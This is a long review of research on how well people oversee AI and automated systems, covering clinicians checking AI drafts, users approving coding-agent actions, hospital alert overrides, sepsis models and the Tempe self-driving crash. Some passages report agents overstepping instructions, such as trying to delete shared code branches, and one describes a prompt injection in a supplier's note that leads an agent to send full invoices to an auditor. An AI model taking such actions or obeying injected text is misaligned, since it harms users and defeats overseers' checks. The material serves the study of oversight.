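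In the studies so far, doctors made a diagnosis with advice beside it. Reviewing a finished text may be harder, because the draft already looks like an answer. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors missed each error, and they sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unchanged, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Yet 75% of the doctors found the drafts safe, so asking doctors whether they feel comfortable with a tool evidently doesn't show how many errors they miss.

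Some evidence from practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients, in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before the consultation. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot. It did little better than chance, which suggests that the specialists were not copying the assessments. However, the researchers did not plant errors in the assessments, so the trial doesn't show how specialists would have responded to a bad one. The notes may also have been similar because busy doctors paid little attention to the chatbot.

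None of these trials varied how long people had to decide. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) did so in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, with ordinary participants instead of clinicians, and found that the AI's suggestion influenced people less when they had more time. They proposed giving people the extra time on cases where the model was unsure. That may help with errors the model makes when it is unsure, but not with those it makes confidently.

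### Cases the machine hands over

In the Serengeti experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people classified deferred images slightly better when they knew that the model had deferred. The researchers also tried showing the model's uncertain prediction along with the deferral, and concluded that it was best to show only the deferral. The model's prediction on a deferred image still influences people, even when it carries almost no information.

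An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with 259 clinicians compared the effects of withholding an AI's prediction and showing a wrong one. When the AI was likely to be wrong, clinicians working alone diagnosed accurately 66% of the time. Their accuracy was 56% when they saw the wrong prediction and 64% when the AI deferred to them by withholding it. Deferral therefore prevented most of the drop in accuracy.

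Their treatment decisions were less encouraging. After a deferral, the clinicians missed more needed treatments than they did without AI, but they did not give fewer unnecessary ones, as they would have if they had only become more reluctant to treat. They had become worse at telling who needed treatment, and d′, the signal-detection measure of this ability, fell from roughly 0.75 to 0.43. Either the deferral or tiredness could explain the decline. Asking the clinicians to be more willing to treat would not have fixed this, because they would have missed fewer needed treatments but given more unnecessary ones.

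### Checking an agent's finished work

An agent often gives its user a finished product, such as a program or the answer to a research question, and the user must decide whether to accept it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this decision with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two were correct, two had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and two passed the check but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent, and they moved on when the check passed and they were satisfied.

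Participants found and repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In most of the tasks where they failed, they were not obviously careless. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those 65 the extra check was general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example did not reveal this. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance was not zero.

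In 35 tasks, participants tested something relevant to the requirements and the results exposed the defect. In five of these they did not recognise the defect, and in four more they understood it but did not fix it. Counting tests or clicks would have made most of these people look like active overseers. Participants' confidence was no better a guide, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed tasks with a rating.

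Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of this difference is a result of finding the defect, since repairing it also takes time, so it doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others. The share of silent defects resolved rose with skill, from 17% for the six beginners to 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced ones. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

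Feedback seems to have helped. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for part of this gain. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they aimed their tests better and interpreted the results better, which supports planting known errors in real work. The effect of seeing a failure may not last as long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the result only hints that a single success can make a reviewer less careful.

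Outside the laboratory, developers also treat passing tests as proof of correctness, according to research on experienced programmers that Mitchell and colleagues cite. The same programmers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what the agent would do. People usually rely on plans and summaries when the work is too long to read, so it matters whether these help them find errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the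 agent could not find the price for a child and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. The complete record did not help participants much, because it was long and the estimated price was one line in it.

The second study replaced the long record with a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text that cited its evidence, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. Each format was used with different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's procedure seemed reasonable. It usually was, but the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one of the steps.

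For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record, linked each requirement to the evidence, and compared this version with the original display. Another 12 people each judged four finished tasks with each version, with about five minutes per task. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants found errors faster with the checklist, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but not more often. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two decisions out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the checklist.

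Participants' confidence when they were wrong did rise, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. One likely cause is the row of green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers added the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a step that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. This kind of summary can make the agent's account quicker to read, but it can't expose a false statement in it. Participants were free to use the browser, and many did the task themselves. They might not do that with an agent that is supposed to save them work.

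### Approving an agent's next step

Approval comes before the damage, so catching a problem then should be more valuable, but the person may see only a single step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the request is suspicious, because the recipient is the right one and the file name is harmless. Grigorev was in a similar position when his agent announced its command without mentioning the swapped record.

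The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The first group of 20 saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second group of 20 also saw the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third group also saw the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth group had the same facts as the third, but with the relevant events joined into one sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The sentence never described the action as a violation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the pooled counts.

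| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Sensitivity (d′) | Reluctance to refuse (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Instruction and stated consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

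Better information improved both reviewers' ability and their willingness. If only willingness had changed between the first row and the last, reviewers would have refused about 21% of the harmless requests, but they refused 14%. They also took twice as long and had a heavier workload. The extra time is trivial for someone who answers three requests a day, but someone who answers a hundred would spend almost an hour on them instead of less than half an hour.

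Most of the gain came from adding facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the volunteers approved seven of 30 with each display. Unlike real users, they always saw correct statements of the consequences. In a separate test, the monitoring software meant to produce these statements detected 89% of violations, so a reviewer would have had no such warning about the other 11%.

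Fewer prompts would give people more time for each one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing the trip publicly. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user. The third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

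People who were asked to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven that went beyond the task. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. In the second group, the model correctly referred all seven to the user, and people allowed 46% of them. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and later approved 67% of the actions beyond the task that they were asked about. In total, 60% of the actions beyond the task went ahead in that group.

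Not all of these approvals were mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which almost everyone allowed and many people might want. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%. But 17 of the 23 people in the third group let the assistant read their private messages, and those approvals look more like mistakes because they had asked for the chance to refuse.

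Yan interprets this as a gap between stating a preference and committing to it. Perhaps setting the rules also made people feel protected. Part of the third group joined later, without random assignment, so some of the difference may come from who was in the group. Still, this group answered 11 prompts on average instead of 18 and was the least strict of the three. Eighteen decisions are too few to cause much approval fatigue, so the result doesn't refute Turan's argument for escalating less. But it suggests that people who see fewer requests won't automatically examine each one more closely. All three groups reported a high degree of control.

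*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It tested people on websites with manipulative designs, such as terms hidden far down a page. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. Often they hadn't recognised the manipulation, but stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Supervising made them more willing to intervene but little or no better at spotting the manipulation. Intervening on this basis works where stopping the agent has little downside. Participants' attention also narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and several missed actions while switching between its written plan and the browser.

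### When adding a person helps

A reviewer who misses a quarter of the errors may still be well worth having, depending on what the same reviewer does to correct outputs. Checking reduces the total harm if

share wrong × hit rate × cost of an error > share right × false alarm rate × cost of a needless refusal

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the best display refused 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of harmless ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, their review does more good than harm only when at least 16% of requests are unsafe. If an unsafe action is 50 times as harmful as a needless refusal, review does more good than harm when as few as one request in 270 is unsafe. Both figures assume that reviewers stay as alert when unsafe requests are rare as they were in the experiment, where half the requests were unsafe. Research on rare targets gives good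 reason to doubt this.

In diagnosis, overruling a correct answer can do as much harm as accepting a wrong one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with others who used conventional resources. The model did well by itself, but the physicians who had access to it could not make full use of its advice and did not reason significantly better than the others. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work that suggests larger benefits when doctors receive training in AI or work through the case with the model.

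The wider literature shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, also found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. Doctors with AI may still do better than doctors without it, so a hospital choosing between those two options may gain from the software even if the doctor adds nothing to it.

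As AI improves, there will be fewer tasks on which people are better overall, but they can still contribute information that the system lacks. For example, users of a web agent know what they want. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies in which people working with such agents achieved more than the agents did alone. In these studies, users could edit the plan or take over the browser, so they were doing part of the work as well as judging it.

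A model can also narrow the choices a person has to consider. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, an uncertain model gives the person a short list of answers, which contains the right one with a probability that the designers choose. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people who could choose freely. People limited to the list cannot correct the model when the right answer is missing, but the designers know in advance how often that will happen.

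Clinical notes are perhaps the clearest case of successful checking. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatic transcripts from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who took part in the conversation, or can play the recording, can compare the text with what was said, whereas a doctor reading a plausible diagnosis has to rely on memory for something to compare it with. Reviewers of notes still had trouble with omissions, because they had to remember what the patient said to notice that it was missing.

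## Records of how overseers behave in daily use

Most people in these experiments knew they were being studied, and they checked an AI's work for a session rather than for months. Logs from products in daily use cover the long routine, real deadlines, and risks to people's own data or patients that experiments leave out. They can also show changes that take hundreds of decisions to develop. But a log normally contains only what a person clicked and when. It doesn't show what the person read or understood, or whether the decision was right, so somebody has to judge a sample of cases separately.

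Records show more about how overseers behave in some roles than in others. UN rules require Level 3 cars to keep records, which show when a driver ignores a takeover request. A driver supervising a Level 2 car often gets no such request, so the record of a near miss may look the same whether or not the driver was watching.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code, the agent that Grigorev used. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless users changed the setting. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people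 with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is cut off.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The figures fit that conclusion, but they also fit other explanations. A user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because the agent already waits for approval. Interruptions could therefore rise when users stop approving each action, even if they pay no more attention than before. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and those in the data are unusually heavy users. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

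The reasons users interrupt an agent are more informative about safety than how often they do it. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but danger was not among the five most common reasons. Users seem to interrupt mainly to steer the work, so a rising interruption rate is weak evidence that they are catching harmful actions.

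How much overseers could catch also depends on how long the agent works between contacts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. An overseer who returns after 45 minutes is reviewing finished work, even if the manual describes a different role.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Most of these stops had little to do with risk. The agent offered the user a choice of approaches in 35% of them and sought approval before an action in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

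Human involvement seems to decrease as tasks get harder. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### What a 97% approval rate means

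Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. The product and its users changed in between, so the rise does not prove that anyone became less careful. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

These rates describe only the prompts that people still saw, and many users had largely given up their assigned role before answering any. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. In most cases the rule covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

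Anthropic believes such a high approval rate suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, but it could also mean that nearly all the requests deserved approval. Among the customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, and most of those were presumably intended. A careful user and a careless one could also have nearly the same approval rate. Suppose that five requests in every 1,000 are harmful, and that users turn down 2.5% of the harmless ones for ordinary reasons, such as a change of mind. A user who catches every harmful request would approve 97.0% of the total, while one who catches one in seven would approve 97.4% and let through more than four of the five harmful requests on average.

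The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't settle the question either. It shows that users are willing to say no, but people often do so because they prefer another design, not because the plan is dangerous.

To tell careless approvals from correct ones, a developer has to know which requests were harmful. Experts can grade a random sample of approved and refused actions. The developer can also compare approvals by type of command, since a careful reviewer should refuse more often, and take longer, when a command deletes data than when it lists files. The most direct method is to plant requests known to be harmful. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and those who got through 50 prompts may have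 been quicker and less careful from the start. Even so, the decline is consistent with the fatigue that Turan simulated but did not observe in people.

Harmful requests from real work are much harder to collect. To test auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, Anthropic could gather only 52 real examples of the agent overstepping its instructions. In each, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. In one typical case, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and it tried to delete the shared copies as well. People approve such actions partly because they look like sensible problem-solving. Because the examples include only actions that someone caught, they can't be used to count similar requests that went through unnoticed.

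The nearest thing to a count of real failures comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, which a model then graded for harm. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval clearly doesn't stop every harmful action, but the comparison between the modes is less reliable. Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems. Some of the harmful commands may also have run without a prompt because a standing rule allowed them.

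Other companies describe the same problem. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, says that approving each action is "already showing strain". It cites responses to a US government consultation in which both Perplexity and Anthropic called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. In the same consultation, Microsoft argued for sending people only actions that are uncertain or have a larger impact. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit the weakness by wearing reviewers down with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

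These are statements by firms that would benefit from fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and in August 2026 it made this mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts Anthropic's case against constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. He also wants independent confirmation that the check stops malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

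### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have counted dismissed alerts for far longer than software companies have counted approvals. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software typically shows a warning, which the doctor can override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of such warnings and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

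Unlike most data on agents, some of these studies include a judgment of whether the override was right. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An older study, summarised in HealthExec's *Study*, covered 157,483 alerts of many kinds. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and about half of those overrides were appropriate. The reasons clinicians enter rarely show whether they considered the alert, because the most common ones, such as "Will monitor", fit a considered decision as well as a reflex. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

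An override rate is a poor measure of alert fatigue, although researchers often use it as one. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. They recommend looking for a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also suggest that fatigued clinicians would dismiss all kinds of alerts at similarly high rates. If clinicians dismiss some kinds much more than others, they are still distinguishing between them, rightly or wrongly, and showing fewer alerts may not help.

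*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides data for this test. The alerts warned that a patient had a gene variant that slows the breakdown of certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, prescribers overrode 34% to 40% of them each year, with no significant trend. They overrode 30% of alerts for patients with the more serious form of the variant and 39% for those with the milder form. The largest difference was by patient history, with prescribers overriding 60% of alerts for patients who had already received one of these drugs and 4% for those who had not (calculated from the published counts).

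The overrides look much more like judgment than fatigue. A doctor may reasonably continue a drug that a patient has tolerated, though past tolerance doesn't guarantee that the doctor is right. The alerts were also rare (2,361 in five years) and specific to the patient, so prescribers had little chance to grow tired of them. Emergency departments overrode 4% of alerts and rheumatologists 57%, so an average across specialties would have described neither group accurately.

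The design of an alert can matter as much as the person receiving it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54%, and reminders 1%. Part of the difference is probably due to the seriousness of the problems, which the levels are meant to reflect. But more than 52,000 reminders led to only 517 interceptions, so a specification that counted reminders as a safeguard would gain very little protection from them.

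### How much warning a sepsis alert gives

Even an alert that doctors take seriously is useful only if it arrives before they would have acted anyway. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. An outside evaluation in 2021 found that it performed poorly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives the main results of that evaluation. At the alert threshold studied, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5.

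Even that figure overstated how well the model could warn staff. In a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before treatment began. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics, the score would rise, and staff would get an alert about an infection that one of them already suspected.

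Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases. It outperformed the first version at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. The table compares when the alert fired with when clinicians first showed suspicion by ordering antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

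| Health system | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians | Lead in the quickest quarter of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 13% | 35 | 7.1 h | 2.4 h or less |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26% | 26 | 3.4 h | none |
| Emory Healthcare | 25% | 22 | 1.4 h | 0.6 h or less |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 21 | 3.2 h | 0.5 h or less |

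A lead of several hours is long enough for a nurse to examine a patient and for a doctor to order tests. But these lead times apply only to patients the model flagged correctly. The other 40% of cases had no alert before sepsis set in. The evaluation also left out patients who became septic within the first hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of cases depending on the site. Clinicians saw the alerts during the study, so some of their orders may have been responses to an alert. If so, the lead time partly measures how long they took to react.

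Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version silently in nine hospitals in Massachusetts and the surrounding region. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, the median warning came 3.4 hours before the first culture or antibiotics, and a quarter of cases had 0.9 hours' warning or less. The model kept its accuracy when they counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics. Its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, which is often an earlier sign of suspicion. The second version is therefore better than the first at finding patients whom nobody suspects yet, but less accurate for them than its overall AUROC of 0.89.

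Staff need time to act, but they must also find the right patients. At that threshold, the model would have flagged 21% of all visits, or about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 would have had sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right almost nine times in ten, so a high override rate would again not show whether the nurse was careful. If the alert in Hart's hospital was about as precise, a protocol that ordered fluids after every alert would have ordered them mostly for patients without sepsis.

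### Whether use wears away the skill

Logs of approvals and overrides record what people do with a system, but they don't measure how well those people could still do the work without it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this ability declines when people hand over the work, because they have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge. Beginners may never acquire the skills that supervision needs. Mitchell and colleagues add that the systems could get worse too, because developers commonly train models on human feedback, and feedback from less skilled overseers would reinforce poor behaviour. Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve fewer actions individually is consistent with this argument but doesn't test it, because a test has to measure how people perform without the AI.

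*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI software. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the software can mark suspected ones on the screen. According to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*, the data covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors.

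These doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had thought there might be a small effect but had not expected one this large. They found the drop especially notable because every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They saw it in several centres and in most of the doctors, which makes it less likely that a few individuals caused it.

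The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall in adenoma detection. Workload is the obvious candidate, since doctors under more pressure might well find fewer adenomas without losing any skill. In a comment for the UK's Science Media Centre, republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived.

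Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost an ability. Someone used to seeing suspicious spots marked on the screen may search less actively when the marks are missing, and might recover within weeks of working without them. Measuring the same doctors again after those weeks would help to distinguish the two explanations. A reminder might be enough to correct a habit, but restoring a lost skill would take regular practice without the software.

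## Crash and incident investigations

Accident investigations can sometimes reconstruct a single event to a fraction of a second, whereas usage records cover thousands of ordinary decisions but reveal little about each one. Ideally, investigators establish when the overseer could first have noticed a sign of trouble, when an alert came, when the overseer acted, and the last moment when acting would have worked. They can then tell whether the overseer missed a chance to act in time or never had one.

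### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 kilometres an hour, with a vehicle operator in the driver's seat as the only employee on board. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take control in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

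| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Has a clear line of sight to her but is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and does not expect her to enter the car's lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an object partly in its lane | Still looking down |
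| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Based on NTSB's figures, full braking had to begin about 1.1 seconds before the impact to stop the car in time. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 9 metres per second squared on that road, which means it would have needed about 20 metres to stop. The operator looked up at about the moment when even an instant response would have been too late to stop the car, and the alert sounded almost a second after that. If it had sounded as soon as the system recognised the emergency, she would have had only a tenth of a second to react before full braking had to begin.

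The operator therefore had to notice the pedestrian unaided. If an attentive driver needs a second and a half to recognise a person in the road and brake, she had to notice the pedestrian at least 2.6 seconds before the impact. By then the pedestrian had been in her line of sight for three seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

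That conclusion depends on how visible the pedestrian was. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the dashboard video, where she appears only about two seconds before the impact. Two seconds would have left the operator 0.9 seconds to respond, making her task almost impossible. But a police officer driving slowly towards a colleague with a bicycle could see the colleague from 194 metres away, a distance the car in the crash would have covered in almost ten seconds. The officer knew what to look for, so the operator would have had less than ten seconds, but clearly more than two.

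Even an operator watching the road might have waited too long to intervene. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the system misread an object. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them to look out for such people, but the software did not account for them. An operator who had seen the car pass many such people safely would have had little reason to suspect this gap. Some drivers in the Volvo track experiment crashed in much the same way.

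About nineteen minutes earlier, the same operator had responded promptly to an alert. The system sounded it because it was switching itself off, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to a signal, but she did not keep watching without one. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet used to record events, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme.

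Uber's engineering decisions had made her the main protection in an emergency. The software was designed to brake hard only if it could prevent a collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo to solve both technical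 problems and left the emergency braking on. Much of the risk left to the operator had therefore been avoidable.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. After a tablet made recording simpler, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it test more cars. NTSB found that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The checks usually followed a report of a possible violation, so the true number of violators may have been much higher. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed footage of this operator, who had completed the route 73 times and received an award for her performance.

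The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less because it usually works, among the contributing factors. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of this complacency. An alert person could probably have done what the role required in those six seconds, but Uber had no good evidence that its operators would stay alert for a whole shift.

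### Crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided

Uber's operator was a trained employee, but most people who supervise a car are customers with no such training. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined crashes involving these customers when it investigated Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of those, they could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

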